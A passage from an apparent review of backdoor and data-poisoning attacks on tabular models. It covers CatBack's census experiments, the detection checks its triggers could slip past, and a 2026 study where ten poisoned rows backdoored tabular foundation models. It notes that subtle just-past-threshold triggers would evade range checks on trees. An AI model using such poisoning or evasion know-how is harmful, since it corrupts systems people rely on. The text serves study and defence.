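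The census experiments assume much more. A person applying for credit can't choose an age, and a lender may check an occupation or a marital status. CatBack keeps each value within its normal range, but it doesn't rule out impossible combinations, such as a husband recorded as female, so a check for contradictory entries could catch some triggers that outlier filters miss. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of how noticeable a change to a table is, and that it may take a specialist to judge whether features fit together.

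Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used an easily noticed trigger that set some features ten standard deviations above their mean. Ten poisoned rows out of 2,000 gave success rates of 95.9 and 99.7 per cent on two foundation models, which take labelled examples as input when they make a prediction. The XGBoost model in the comparison was trained on clean data, so the experiment does not measure a backdoor in trees. A range check would stop this trigger, but an attacker targeting a tree does not need such extreme values, because a value just beyond a split threshold follows the same branch as one far beyond it.
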